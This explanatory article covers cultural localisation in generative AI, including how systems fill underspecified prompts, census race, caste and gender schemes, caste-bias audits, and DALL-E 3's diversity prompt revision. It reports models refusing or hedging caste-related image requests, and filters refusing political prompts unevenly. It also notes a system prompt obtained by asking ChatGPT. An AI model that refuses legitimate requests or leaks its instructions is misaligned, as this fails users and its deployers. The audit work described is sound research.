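# Cultural localisation of generative AI: how outputs fit different societies

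## What cultural localisation is and how a system fills in what a prompt leaves out

Cultural localisation means adapting generated text or images to the society that will use them or that they depict. Software companies have localised products for decades, changing currencies, dates, pictures and examples along with the language. With generative AI, this work happens at the moment of use, because the system makes each picture or paragraph from a short request (the prompt). The prompt never contains everything the output has to show.

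Suppose that four people, in Lagos, São Paulo, Delhi and Seoul, each ask an image generator for "a wedding". None of them names a country. Before there is a picture, the system has to settle:

- who the couple are: their sex, age and skin colour and, by implication, their ethnicity
- which rite this is, if there is one, and who conducts it
- where it takes place: a church, a temple, a registry office, a hired hall, a tent across the street
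- what the couple and the guests wear, and which colours count as festive
- how many guests there are (forty or six hundred), what they eat, and how much money the scene suggests

A chatbot asked to draft a wedding speech has to fill similar gaps and others, such as how to address the bride's father. Such a request is an underspecified prompt because it leaves out something that the output must show. Whatever the system produces to fill that gap is its default.

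Every image prompt leaves details out. Ferreira (2024), in *Using complex prompts to identify fine-grained biases in image generation through ChatGPT-4o*, points out that nobody describes a picture pixel by pixel, so the system fills in the rest by estimating what most likely goes with the words it has. Longer prompts do not necessarily help, because several sentences about mood and events can still leave open who the person is. Ferreira had ChatGPT-4o write short scenes about people in four occupations, without names or demographic details, and had the image model DALL-E 3 illustrate them. All 20 pastors and all 20 judges came out as White men. This was a small study from mid-2024 with one coder, but the point about prompts does not depend on the models it used.

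Deciding when a default is wrong is harder. A technology conference in Silicon Valley has different attendees from one in Nairobi, and Ferreira argues that no mix of people is correct until the prompt specifies the place. Similarly, a single picture of the wedding with a white dress and a church aisle is not a mistake. It becomes a problem if users in all four cities keep getting that picture, because the system is then presenting one group's way of marrying as the ordinary way, and everyone else has to ask for theirs by name.

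### Where the defaults come in

A commercial system runs through a series of components, and any of them can add details to the wedding. The first is the training data. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) traced the places mentioned in English captions for 20 everyday things, such as houses and flags, from three large image collections. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0% of the samples, Africa for 3.8% and South America for 1.8%.

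Developers then train the model further, often on human preferences. For images, they may use a reward model, which has learned to score pictures by how much people like them. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) adjusted the output of three small image generators to raise these scores, using prompts that left ethnicity open ("a photo of a doctor working at the hospital"). With two widely used reward models, ImageReward and HPS, more than 80% of the images of Black subjects were classified as White after the adjustment.

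Language models also change at this stage. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) asked seven small open models, before and after post-training, which of two countries had acted more justifiably in a dispute. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was neutral about China before post-training and favoured it at odds of roughly 18 to 1 afterwards. This is indirect evidence for cultural defaults, because taking sides in a border incident is different from knowing how people marry. Later training also pushes models in different directions. In *Whose Norms?* (2026), it made Llama readier to put personal preference above cultural norms, while DeepSeek and Mistral became more likely to follow norms.

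The next influence is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before the user's request. According to Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) in *Position is Power*, the model's developer writes one part, the company that deploys the model adds another, and the user normally sees neither. These instructions can affect how the model handles requests that leave details out. The April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, in Anthropic's *System Prompts*, states that when minor details are missing people typically want "a reasonable attempt now, not to be interviewed first", and instructs the model to use any available tool, including a location lookup, before asking the user. Anthropic publishes one version for its current models and leaves others unpublished, according to the overview in its *System prompts*.

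Many image services then apply prompt revision, in which a language model expands the user's request before the image model receives it, usually without telling the user. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) audits this step across 31 pairings of language and place. It prints some of the rewrites, which filled in most of the details the user had left open. In March 2026, Google's Imagen 4 turned "a couple" into a man and a woman embracing on a beach at sunset, he in a linen shirt and khaki shorts, she in a white sundress. In January 2025, DALL-E 3 turned "a family" into a picnic with an East Asian mother, a Caucasian father, a Black daughter, a South Asian son and a Middle-Eastern toddler.

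The image model fills in what remains. In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) trained a second model to answer questions about details the prompt had not mentioned, using the internal state of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium partway through its 28 steps. Layout, lighting and viewpoint were already fairly readable at step 6, whereas clothing, hair and colour became much more readable later. If a wedding image followed that pattern, the positions of the couple and their guests would settle before the dress. A text model fills its gaps word by word, and each choice narrows the options for the next.

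The output filters come last. Jang, Son and colleagues (2026) note in *CuRSE-Bench* that these typically apply one label for harm in every market, so a gesture or symbol that offends in only one society can pass. Filters can also treat countries unevenly. In the audit by Urman and colleagues, DALL-E 3 refused 72% of the political prompts about mainland China and under 17% of those about English-speaking countries, while Imagen 4 refused nothing. This sort of filter might block an image of an election rally but will seldom block one of a wedding. Some systems also generate several candidates and keep the one that a reward model scores highest, so the preferences from the earlier stage can affect the output a second time.

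When a prompt names no culture, the culture that a model's output most resembles can vary by topic. *Metaphors We Compute By* (2026) compared the metaphors that language models wrote when no culture was named with those they wrote for particular countries. For time, the unprompted metaphors were closer to the American set than to the Indian or Brazilian ones, and for death they were closer to the American set than to the Chinese or Indian ones. Family was an exception, and overall the default did not consistently favour one culture.

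### Translation, the user's society and the society depicted

Translation changes the language of a text and tries to keep everything else. Localisation changes the everything else. Cohere's *Why Cultural Awareness is Essential for Global AI* (2026), a survey by an AI company, has a neat example. A user in Egypt asked, in English, "what is the average cost of a wedding", and got estimates unrelated to what weddings in Egypt cost. Nothing needed translating. The answer was simply about somewhere else. (With 81 respondents, whom the company found through social media and research contacts, the survey shows that such failures happen and says little about how often.)

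A system that translates a prompt without telling the user can remove a clue to the setting. If the Seoul user types "a wedding" in Korean, the language may be the only such clue. Urman and colleagues found that DALL-E 3 and Imagen 4 returned every revised prompt in English, whatever language the user had written in. GPT-Image 1.5, tested in April 2026, left about half in languages other than English.

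Whether the clue was worth keeping depends on whether the user has in mind the society they live in or belong to, or the one the picture or story is supposed to depict. These are often the same, so they are easy to confuse. But a user in Seoul may want a picture of Lagos for a school worksheet or a travel article, and then Korean dress and faces are errors. The user's own society still matters for other parts of the output. The caption should be in Korean, prices might need converting to won, and the text should explain customs that a Lagos reader would take for granted.

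Most of the signals a system has are about the user, such as the language of the prompt and the user's location. OpenAI states that ChatGPT may use an approximate location from the user's IP address to give relevant local results. This suits a search for restaurants, where the user is normally in the place the answer is about. For a prompt about "a wedding", assuming the two places are the same is a guess, and the signals can disagree. If a Korean speaker lives in São Paulo, the language points to Korea and the IP address to Brazil, but the wedding may be a Korean-Brazilian one that matches neither default.

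### Nationality and language as stand-ins for culture

Studies of localisation mostly compare countries or languages, for practical reasons. Census and survey data are organised by country, and researchers can use a gazetteer to match place names in captions to countries, as Basu and colleagues did. Language is even easier to identify because it is visible in the prompt.

People's own accounts of their culture are less tidy. van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI*, surveyed 5,629 people in 13 countries and asked them to pick the three social identities, out of 19, that matter most when they think about culture. Across all countries 48% chose religion or tradition, 36% nationality and 34% ethnicity or tribe. For the countries of the four wedding requests, the shares were:

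| Identity chosen | Nigeria | Brazil | India | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion or tradition | 60% | 53% | 57% | 32% |
| Ethnicity or tribe | 70% | 27% | 25% | 33% |
| Nationality | 27% | 46% | 38% | 31% |
| Family | 42% | 41% | 40% | 40% |
| Race or colour | 20% | 21% | 4% | 8% |
| Caste | 1% | 1% | 12% | 0% |

Most respondents in Nigeria did not put "Nigerian" among their top three labels, so a system that localises to Nigeria as a whole misses the distinction they care about most. The survey has similar gaps. It ran in English in both Nigeria and India, and its published age breakdown for Nigeria includes nobody over 34.

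A country label hides minorities, because the average for the country mostly describes its largest groups. It also hides migrants and their children, who may keep the customs of one place under the laws of another. Language is ambiguous because several societies can share one. Portuguese is spoken in Brazil, Portugal, Angola and Mozambique, and the users in Lagos and Delhi can send the same two-word prompt in English as someone in Boston. In these cases, the system tends to favour the larger or richer society. Cohere cites earlier studies in which models associated French mainly with France, over other French-speaking regions, and answered in Bengali when the prompt was in Assamese. Training data probably contributes. South America accounts for 26.4% of the countries in the Spanish captions that Basu and colleagues examined, so a Spanish prompt carries some information about place, but not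 enough to tell Bolivia from Spain.

Country and language are still useful categories, but they are coarse, and a result for "India" describes whatever the study counted as Indian. *Global AI Cultures*, an opinion article in a computing magazine, draws on the critic Raymond Williams, who argued for using the plural "cultures" for groups within a nation as well as for nations. The article warns against treating AI as if it had no cultural location, and against the opposite error of reducing each culture to a stereotype.

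### Three ways an output can fail

The most obvious failure is output that fits the wrong society, as in the text example of the Egyptian user's wedding budget. Images often mix societies together. *Back to the Communities* (2025) asked people in several countries to judge pictures of their own societies. Participants reported that the pictures included elements from other cultures, sometimes those of neighbouring countries, and clothing was a recurring complaint. Outsiders can easily miss these errors because they may not know which country a costume comes from.

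An output can also show the right society as a stereotype. *Culture in Action* (2025) extracted the features that image models exaggerated for particular countries and activities. For celebrations in Brazil, the top three were people in bikinis and swimwear, too many Brazilian flags, and favela backgrounds. For eating in France, they were chandeliers, baguettes and croissants. All of these exist, but the models show them too often and let them crowd out the rest of the scene. When the same few features appear whatever the topic, the result is cultural flattening.

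The third failure is depicting the right society but showing only its majority. If a system draws every Delhi wedding as a prosperous Hindu one, each picture may be accurate in every detail, but the weddings of the city's Muslims, Sikhs and Christians are left out. Detecting this requires a large batch of images and a standard to compare it with, and even then a headcount can mislead. In Ferreira's 2024 images, women appeared in the background of 17 of the 20 pastor scenes, so a count of everyone in the frame would have found many women but missed that none of them was the pastor.

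Fixing one of these failures can cause another. If a developer adds landmarks and traditional dress to set a wedding picture clearly in Lagos rather than London, the picture shows the right society but becomes more stereotypical. Always drawing the statistically typical Lagos wedding would avoid the stereotype, but it would leave out everyone in Lagos who marries some other way.

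## Race, caste and gender categories that differ between societies

Anyone checking whether a system leaves out Delhi's Muslims, Sikhs and Christians first has to decide which groups to sort the people in its pictures into. Governments classify people very differently. The United States counts them by race, Brazil by colour, and India by religion and caste, while France mostly refuses to count them in any of these ways. Developers and auditors of AI systems tend to start from something close to the US list, because many of their datasets and tools already contain it.

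### How a category scheme enters a system

Category schemes often enter AI systems as labels in training data. *One Label, One Billion Faces* (Khan and Fu, 2021) describes how researchers usually make a dataset of faces for testing fairness. They gather photographs from the web or an older collection, and annotators assign each face a race by looking at it, without asking the person photographed. A common set of labels is White, Black, East Asian and South Asian, which is based partly on US census categories and partly on what looks visually distinct. New datasets often reuse old ones, so a set of labels can spread well beyond the project that chose it.

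Developers then use the labels to train classifiers, which assign a category to a picture of a face. Many audits of image generators run the generated pictures through a classifier and count the results. If such an audit finds that 70% of generated doctors are White, the classifier put 70% of them in the category labelled White in its training data. The audit cannot measure anything missing from the labels, such as caste.

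A developer's instructions can also bring one society's categories into a model's outputs. If a developer tells a model to vary the "descent" and gender of the people it draws, for instance, religion, caste and class will stay at their defaults unless the model happens to change them too.

### One person under four national schemes

Take an imaginary woman called Mary. She has dark brown skin and comes from Kerala, in southern India. Her family is Christian and also Dalit, meaning that it belongs to the communities that higher castes treated as untouchable. (Caste has its roots in Hindu society, but Indian Christians and Muslims have castes too.) Her answers to four national censuses might look like this:

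| Census | What it asks | Mary's answer |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2020 | Hispanic origin, then one or more races | Not Hispanic; Asian Indian |
| Brazil, 2022 | "Colour or race": white, black, brown, yellow or Indigenous | Black or brown, as she sees herself |
| India, 2027 | Religion; Scheduled Caste or Tribe; caste | Christian; not a Scheduled Caste; whatever caste name she gives |
| France | Nationality and place of birth | Indian; born in India |

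US racial categories have changed repeatedly. In *Racial categories in machine learning*, Benthall and Haynes (2019) trace them from the first census in 1790, which counted free White people, "all other free persons" and slaves separately. The 1890 census had a category for people who were "one-fourth black", the 1930 census treated anyone with any African ancestry as Negro, and since 2000 people have been able to tick more than one race. In 1923 the Supreme Court denied citizenship to Bhagat Singh Thind, who was born in Punjab, because it considered him Caucasian but not white. The latest federal standard, from 2024, merges the questions on race and Hispanic origin and adds a Middle Eastern or North African category.

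Brazil's question is more about appearance. In 2022, 45.3% of Brazilians described themselves as brown (*parda*), 43.5% as white and 10.2% as black. "Yellow" means East Asian origin, so Mary has no box for her ancestry and would have to answer by colour. A person's category can therefore change when they move to another country. Khan and Fu point out that someone who is Black in the United States may not be Black in Brazil, and Benthall and Haynes give the example of a Latin American of European ancestry who becomes Hispanic on arriving in the United States.

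Since independence, India's censuses have recorded people's religion and whether they belong to a Scheduled Caste or Scheduled Tribe, the groups that the constitution lists for affirmative action. Scheduled Caste status covers only Hindus, Sikhs and Buddhists. *Caste returns to census after 1931* (Kumar, 2026) reports that the next census will also ask everyone's caste, for the first time since 1931. Most of the country will answer in 2027. Enumerators will probably write down what people tell them rather than choose from a list, according to The Pioneer's *Census 2027 to collect caste details for first time* (2026).

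Recording caste as free text is risky. In *Open-ended caste census could be chaotic; AI cannot fix errors* (Nair, 2026), J. K. Bajaj, a member of a government commission on disadvantaged castes, explains that one caste can be recorded under several spellings, such as Balija and Balaja, and that names such as Bhandari or Modi can refer to different communities depending on the region. A government survey in 2011 produced about 4.6 million different caste responses, and the government later told the Supreme Court that the data were too inaccurate to use.

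France's Constitutional Council ruled in 2007 that studies of diversity may use objective facts such as names, geographic origin or previous nationality, but may not classify people by race or ethnic origin. France therefore has no official racial breakdown of its population to compare with a set of AI-generated pictures.

Mary's American answer is not enough to work out her Indian ones. An image generator told to show more Asian people could comply by drawing Koreans, who count as yellow on the Brazilian form and whom an Indian viewer would call foreigners.

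### How consistently face datasets label race

Datasets that use the same four racial labels may not apply them to the same people. Khan and Fu tested this by training a classifier on each of four datasets (FairFace, BFW, RFW and LAOFIW) and having all four classify the same faces. A classifier learns its dataset's unwritten rules for assigning race, so when two classifiers disagree about a face, the datasets' rules may differ. The BFW classifier gave the expected label to 90.3% of held-out BFW faces, but to only 72.2% on average for the other three datasets. The FairFace classifier did best on datasets other than its own, at 81.0%.

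Another explanation is that the datasets have similar rules but contain different kinds of faces. To check, Khan and Fu split each dataset into thirds and trained a classifier on each third. Classifiers from the same dataset generally agreed with one another more than classifiers from different datasets did, despite having much less training data. The exception was LAOFIW, the smallest dataset. These results suggest that the rules differ.

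The measure of agreement was Fleiss' kappa, κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), where P is how often the classifiers agree and Pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. A score of 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Averaged over the four datasets, the scores were 0.78 for Black faces, 0.73 for Asian, 0.65 for South Asian and 0.62 for White. Khan and Fu then collected faces from eight ethnic groups, two for each category:

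| Region | More agreement | Less agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Gambian, 0.89 | Ethiopian, 0.58 |
| Europe | Icelandic, 0.94 | Sardinian, 0.49 |
| South Asia | Bengali, 0.70 | Balochi, 0.35 |
| East and South-East Asia | Korean, 0.96 | Filipino, 0.47 |

The samples were small (27 to 49 faces each), so the scores are rough, but the gaps are large. The gaps also make the high score for Black faces less reassuring. Khan and Fu suspect the datasets agree because they are built on the same narrow idea of who is Black. Most African Americans have West or Central African ancestry, so a dataset with many American photographs may contain few people who look Ethiopian.

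Broad racial categories can make an audit of generated images too lenient or too strict. A generator that drew only West African faces could get full marks for including Black people. A classifier might label a bride from Nagaland, in India's north-east, as East Asian and so count an accurate picture of an Indian wedding as an error. Balancing the training data by race does not solve this. Khan and Fu discuss a tool for sharpening blurred photographs that sometimes turned minority faces White. Even with equal numbers of each race in its training data, the tool might turn a blurred photograph of an Ethiopian into a face that fit the right category but still did not look Ethiopian.

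### The dilemma of using or ignoring race

Benthall and Haynes argue that dropping unreliable racial labels also fails, because a system that ignores race in a segregated society still learns from the segregation. Their example is COMPAS, a program that predicts whether US defendants will reoffend. It did not use race, but it wrongly flagged Black defendants as likely to reoffend more often than White ones, because its other inputs correlated with race.

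Using race creates a different problem: it treats a label that an institution assigned at a particular time as a fixed property of the person, and it helps keep unequal categories in use. The labels in the COMPAS analysis came from a county sheriff's office, which had put 343 defendants under "Other". The debate about the algorithm's bias largely ignored how the office had decided each defendant's race.

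Benthall and Haynes propose looking for segregation instead of starting from named races. A system would search for groups of people who live apart or move in separate social circles, and who also share physical features, class or ancestry. Developers would then apply fairness corrections to those groups. The method could appeal to other countries because it needs no national list of categories, and it might detect something like caste in an Indian city. But it is only a sketch, and it would need sensitive data, such as photographs and addresses, about a great many people.

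It is also hard to apply to generated people. A woman in a generated picture has no address, no relatives and no opinion about her own race, so viewers can only judge by appearance, which is the kind of labelling that Benthall and Haynes distrust. It is easier to adopt their advice to record who assigned each label, when and in what circumstances. For a generated bride labelled "South Asian", this would mean recording whether the label came from a classifier, a hired annotator in another country or someone who knows such weddings.

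### Why fairness tests built on US law fit India poorly

Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021), in *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, interviewed 36 researchers, activists and lawyers who work with marginalised Indian communities. They argue that fairness research has adopted US concerns, mainly race and gender, and US legal ideas. Of 138 papers at the field's main conference in 2019 and 2020, only one engaged substantially with a non-Western setting.

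One standard test, equality of opportunity, shows why this matters. Suppose a system decides who gets a loan. It passes the test if people who would repay have the same chance of approval in both groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

Here A is a person's group, Y is whether they would repay and Ŷ is the system's decision.

Testing for caste bias first requires knowing each person's caste. Indian datasets seldom record it, so testers have to guess from surnames, occupations or neighbourhoods. These guesses are unreliable because slums and expensive houses often share a postcode, and the same possession can mean different things in different places. One interviewee said that a motorbike is a nuisance in Mumbai but makes its owner the richest person in a village.

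Data about women is unreliable too. Some women borrowed in the names of male relatives because they expected lenders' scores to be biased against women, so their good repayment records went to the men. Male heads of household also answer surveys on women's behalf, and women often borrow phones, which causes errors in any system that assumes each phone has one user.

Even with perfect data, equal approval rates may be the wrong goal. India's reservations set aside 30% to 80% of places for marginalised groups, depending on the policy. The US Supreme Court has banned various quotas, whereas in India they are legal and common. Nearly all the interviewees brought up reservations as a way to make algorithms fair. A reservation works more like a target distribution (the mix of groups that outputs are supposed to match) than like the equation above.

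Copying a technical remedy can also go wrong. Police stations in eight Indian states used a face-recognition service whose makers had retrained a Western model on photographs of Indian film stars, who are overwhelmingly fair-skinned and conventionally attractive. Sambasivan and colleagues, who describe this case, wrote before image generators were in wide use, and mostly about lending, policing and welfare. The example still fits image generation closely, because a model that learns "Indian" from film stills will similarly default to fair-skinned, conventionally attractive people.

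### Caste in generated text

Training data rarely state a person's caste outright, but surnames, occupations, schools and places suggest it. Researchers therefore usually test for caste bias by changing a surname and comparing the answers. *DECASTE* (Vijayaraghavan and colleagues, 2025) used surnames in tasks where language models had to associate words with people or answer questions about invented characters. Bias scores were especially high when dominant castes were compared with Shudras, the lowest of the four traditional ranks, or Dalits, who fall outside those ranks. In *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, Seth, Choudhary and colleagues audited OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo for caste and religious bias because earlier work had concentrated on identities such as race and gender.

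The subject reached a wider audience in October 2025, when MIT Technology Review reported caste stereotypes in OpenAI's models. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *How AI Models Reproduce Caste Bias* (2026) describes tests in which ChatGPT-5 often completed "The sewage cleaner is" with "Dalit", and overwhelmingly answered "Brahmin", the highest caste, when asked who is clever. In November 2025, OpenAI released IndQA, a benchmark of Indian culture and languages that covers 12 languages and 10 areas of knowledge (*Introducing IndQA*, 2025). A benchmark of cultural understanding does not settle whether a model ranks people by caste, since connecting a surname with sewage work itself requires a fair amount of knowledge about India.

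In an audit published in July 2026, the Center for the Study of Organized Hate also gave identical prompts to Grok, Gemini and Claude. None of them gave a Dalit surname when asked to name the most intelligent engineer in the office or the head of a research lab. When asked who does manual scavenging, the outlawed practice of clearing human waste by hand, all three gave a name without any warning. Gemini and Claude gave names that the audit did not tie to any caste (Kabir Verma and Ramesh Kumar). Grok gave Ramesh Valmiki, whose surname is historically tied to communities forced into that work.

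The audit then tested how the models polish emails and biographies whose subjects call themselves Dalit. Gemini turned "Dalit doctor" into a resident who treats "marginalized communities". Claude kept the word in one run and dropped it in another. Grok, which had produced the crudest stereotype, was the most likely to keep it. A filter that avoided the topic of caste would prevent such stereotypes but remove more of people's own descriptions of themselves. The audit does not report model versions or the number of runs, so these results are examples of what the models can do, not a ranking.

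### Caste in generated images

The most detailed study of images is by Singh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Categories of Caste*. An earlier audit of Stable Diffusion had put caste labels such as "Brahmin" directly in the prompt. Singh and colleagues wanted to know what happens when the prompt contains only a name. They compiled 16 names from different regions, including Muslim and Christian ones, in four sets:

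- upper-caste names (this set also covered middle castes)
- lower-caste names
- names with no surname
- names with a surname that both upper and lower castes use

The prompts covered six everyday topics: food, education, work, worship, migration and neighbourhood. A typical prompt was for a picture of an Indian person with a given name "in a locality". For each topic, the researchers generated one picture of each person and two of each of the 120 possible pairs, which came to 1,536 pictures across the six topics. They used a single model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, in December 2025. They also considered DALL-E, but it cost about twice as much per image.

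The model showed a woman with an upper-caste name smiling on a clean street with flowers. It showed a man with a lower-caste name on a dirty street, in worn-out clothes and with a broom, although the prompt had not mentioned work. In another picture of him, the model added a banner reading "Bhangi Colony", which marks the area as belonging to a particular lower-caste community.

In the pictures of pairs, the upper-caste woman shared a table at mealtimes with an upper-caste Muslim. When her companion had a lower-caste name, she ate in her clean home and the companion ate elsewhere, in one case at a village shack. In a worship scene, a person with no surname led the prayers while one with a lower-caste name sat to the side. Other scenes with lower-caste worshippers were set at small street or village temples instead of large ones. Hindu deities also appeared in the background of homes, schools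 and workplaces, though nothing in the prompt called for them.

Portraits for names that do not clearly indicate caste were mixed. One showed a person selling produce from a basket and another showed someone working with fish, but others showed people standing about in clean clothes or studying in what looked like a college classroom. Singh and colleagues conclude that the model places people in a hierarchy even when the name does not reveal their caste. The evidence for this is weaker than for the clearly marked names. With one portrait per name and topic, the differences might come from a first name, a region, a religion or chance. The paper also describes one man with no surname as a shopkeeper in one passage and as someone without work in another.

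Some prompts also invited the model to separate people by asking for two people in their "respective" localities or eating their "respective" food. The food prompt told the model to assign each person one of three traditional food types, which carry ideas of purity. Comparing the two upper-caste diners with the mixed-caste pair is still informative because both pictures came from the same prompt, but it involves only two pictures. The researchers based their interpretation on notes they wrote about a subset of the images, and they report no rates. They understandably withheld the names to avoid exposing people who bear them, but this prevents anyone from repeating the study exactly. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that names are a kind of category too, and suggest that future tests use scenes without names and several models.

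Singh and colleagues answer the objection that these pictures simply reflect reality by arguing that a picture of a poor Dalit presents the result of discrimination as though it were a trait of the person. They cite a report that 77% of India's manual scavengers are Dalit. That figure makes "Dalit" a likely guess for the caste of a sewage worker, but very few Dalits clean sewers. The man with the broom came from a prompt that gave only a name and a locality, so the figure does not justify showing him with a broom.

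Refusing to draw such pictures is a poor remedy. When Singh and colleagues asked several models for a person of the Balmiki caste during early trials, some refused and others eventually complied but stressed that the person was "dignified". The researchers point out that models do not add this reassurance for upper castes, whose dignity is taken for granted. Caste audits remain voluntary in India, according to the Center for the Study of Organized Hate.

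### Third genders and binary labels

Most audits treat gender as simpler than race and sort the people in the pictures into men and women by appearance, as in Ferreira's counts of pastors and judges. Several South Asian countries legally recognise more than two genders. Nepal's Supreme Court ordered the recognition of a third gender in 2007, Bangladesh's government recognised hijras as a separate gender in 2013, and India's Supreme Court recognised a third gender in 2014. By contrast, a January 2025 executive order made it US federal policy to recognise only two sexes.

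"Hijra" has no exact English equivalent. Sambasivan and colleagues describe hijras as a marginalised intersex or transgender community, and many hijras live in shared households with their own customs. One of their interviewees pointed out that a model built around family households may treat such a household as fraudulent or miss it altogether. Adding a third gender option to a form would therefore record the individuals correctly but could still leave their household misclassified. Samoa's fa'afafine and the muxes of southern Mexico have other roles and histories, so a single worldwide "third gender" label would group together people who have little in common apart from falling outside the two usual categories.

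Suppose a generated picture of the Delhi wedding shows hijras in their traditional role of blessing the couple. A classifier with two outputs will count each of them as a man or a woman, so the audit cannot be used to check whether the system ever shows hijras, or whether it shows them only giving blessings and never as accountants or wedding guests. A third output would help only a little, because appearance does not establish a person's gender. The classifier would have to rely on clothing, make-up or gestures, and would mostly find the hijras who match the stereotype. Text is easier to audit because a story can state that a character is a hijra. The caste audit by Singh and colleagues varied caste, religion and region but had no set of names for gender identity, so it does not show how caste and gender identity combine.

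### Skin-tone scales and locally made lists

Skin-tone scales avoid racial labels by asking annotators only to match a colour. In the 1970s the dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick devised the best-known scale, which sorts skin into six types by its reaction to ultraviolet light. The sociologist Ellis Monk's newer scale, which Google adopted in 2022, has ten shades and covers darker skin in more detail.

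Skin-tone scales capture some differences that racial labels miss. Benthall and Haynes cite evidence that US schools and courts treat lighter-skinned Black people better than darker-skinned ones, and a count of "Black" faces would not reveal that a generator drew only lighter-skinned ones. Skin tone matters in India as well. Many of the people Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed complained that datasets had too few darker-skinned Indians and that scales such as Fitzpatrick's had not been calibrated on the range of Indian skin tones.

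Skin tone is only loosely related to group membership in India. An auditor cannot infer Mary's religion or caste from her place on Monk's scale, because an upper-caste Hindu from the same town may have the same skin tone. A hundred pictures of Delhi weddings could include all ten shades and still show only Hindu couples. In the Gemini pictures, caste was visible in the broom, the banner and the seating, which a colour chart cannot measure.

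Locally made lists of social categories work better. For India, Sambasivan and colleagues list caste, gender, religion, disability, class, ethnicity, and gender identity and sexual orientation, but not race. They also give the clues that tend to reveal each category. An auditor with this list would look for Muslims, people from the north-east and wheelchair users in the wedding pictures, and would know that surnames and food can signal caste.

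Such lists are hard to make and can do harm. India's trouble with 4.6 million caste responses shows that even a government may fail to compile one. Datasets that link names or faces to castes could help employers or landlords discriminate, which is one reason some researchers oppose making them. In France, an official list of ethnic groups would conflict with the constitution.

Local lists of categories also make countries difficult to compare. A count of Dalit professors in pictures of India has no exact equivalent in Brazil, where the closest figure is the share of professors who are black or brown. Auditors could instead compare each set of pictures with its own country's list, but the result would depend on how detailed the list is. With the same number of pictures, more groups will almost always be missing from a list of two hundred castes than from a list of five colours, even if the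 generators are equally narrow.

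## How developers add diversity to generated people

A diversity intervention is a change that a developer makes to the prompts, the training or the sampling (the process that turns random noise into a picture) to widen the range of people in the output. Developers have to choose which groups to represent in advance, and their choice affects requests from everywhere. Auditors work with existing pictures, so they can use a different list of groups for each country. The main historical example of a diversity intervention is in OpenAI's DALL-E 3, released in October 2023, whose treatment of people is unusually well documented.

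### Prompt revision step by step

According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), people in pictures from an early trial were mostly White, young and female, and the model tended towards a Western point of view in general. OpenAI responded through prompt revision. ChatGPT already rewrote users' requests for the image model, so OpenAI tuned it to describe people in more varied ways. The process has three steps:

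1. ChatGPT checks whether the picture will contain people whom the request leaves undescribed. "A wedding" mentions nobody but implies a couple and guests.
2. It chooses attributes for these people and writes them into the prompt. "A portrait of a veterinarian" might become a portrait of a middle-aged Hispanic woman in a white coat.
3. The image model draws the longer prompt. It cannot tell which words came from the user, so it follows the additions as closely as the rest.

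Prompt revision can go wrong at each step. In a scene about tiny potato kings, ChatGPT added a Filipino man and a freckled white woman to the crowd of potato citizens. Added words can also change more than the person, which is one way prompt revision can introduce stereotypes. When OpenAI inserted "Japanese" into a description of an elderly man reading a newspaper in a park, the blurred scenery behind him also changed.

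Describing one person in a prompt can also change how another person looks. OpenAI generated pictures of a concert with a guitarist and a female violinist, specifying only the guitarist's ethnicity. When the guitarist was described as "Asian", the violinist looked similar, but "African" had no such effect. Developers who want control over everyone in a picture therefore have to describe each person separately.

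ChatGPT's instructions for DALL-E 3 apparently required it to vary the race and gender of people in images. The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for AI image generation* reproduces a system prompt that ChatGPT gave when asked. OpenAI has not confirmed the text, but different accounts got the same one, so ChatGPT probably did not invent it. Under this prompt, ChatGPT had to state "DESCENT and GENDER for EACH person" and could not give everyone in an occupation the same gender or race. There were exceptions for memes and the origins of fictional characters. Choices had to be "grounded in reality", but the prompt had no rule about the country or period of the scene.

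Varying people one by one can produce odd groups. In January 2025, DALL-E 3 followed the rule exactly when it drew a picnicking family of five people, each of a different descent. A system could show as wide a range by choosing one descent per picture, drawing a Korean family in one and a Nigerian family in the next, but users who asked for only one picture would not see any variety.

### Why OpenAI did not release the best-scoring version

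OpenAI compared six versions of the rewriting process. Some used the tuned instructions, and some had a second language model rewrite the prompt again.

| ChatGPT's instructions | Second rewrite | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | None | 60.8 |
| Tuned (the version released) | None | 64.0 |
| Untuned | Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | 71.1 |
| Untuned | GPT-4 | 71.6 |
| Tuned | GPT-4 | 75.3 |
| Tuned | Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | 77.1 |

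The second rewrite helped much more than the tuning did, but it meant running another model on every request, which makes users wait longer and complicates the system. OpenAI cited latency, performance and user experience as reasons for releasing the version that scored 64.0.

These scores combine accuracy on several tasks that represent OpenAI's own idea of good behaviour. OpenAI states that they are meaningful only in relation to one another, so a score of 77.1 does not mean that 77% of pictures showed the right people. The demographic tests checked whether ChatGPT had added race and gender to the prompts that needed them, and in what mix, so a system could do well on them and still draw the people badly.

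OpenAI also admitted that its default might not match the population of "every, or even any, specific culture or geographic region". If the same set of instructions is used in Lagos, São Paulo, Delhi and Seoul, the resulting mix of people can match the population of at most one of these cities, and may match none.

### Changing the training data or the sampling

Developers can instead change what the model learns, as OpenAI did on a small scale with DALL-E 3. Women were overrepresented in the sexual images that OpenAI filtered out of its training data, so the filters made the model less likely to generate images of women. OpenAI loosened the broad filters and added narrower ones for the most explicit material, which reduced this bias.

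The advantage of training is that a model can learn who tends to appear in which setting. With enough accurately captioned photographs of weddings in Lagos and Seoul, it could vary the guests appropriately without anyone adding an ethnicity to the prompt. But collecting the photographs and retraining the model costs far more than editing a paragraph of instructions, and the results are harder to predict. For example, OpenAI's filters for sexual content also changed the balance of men and women.

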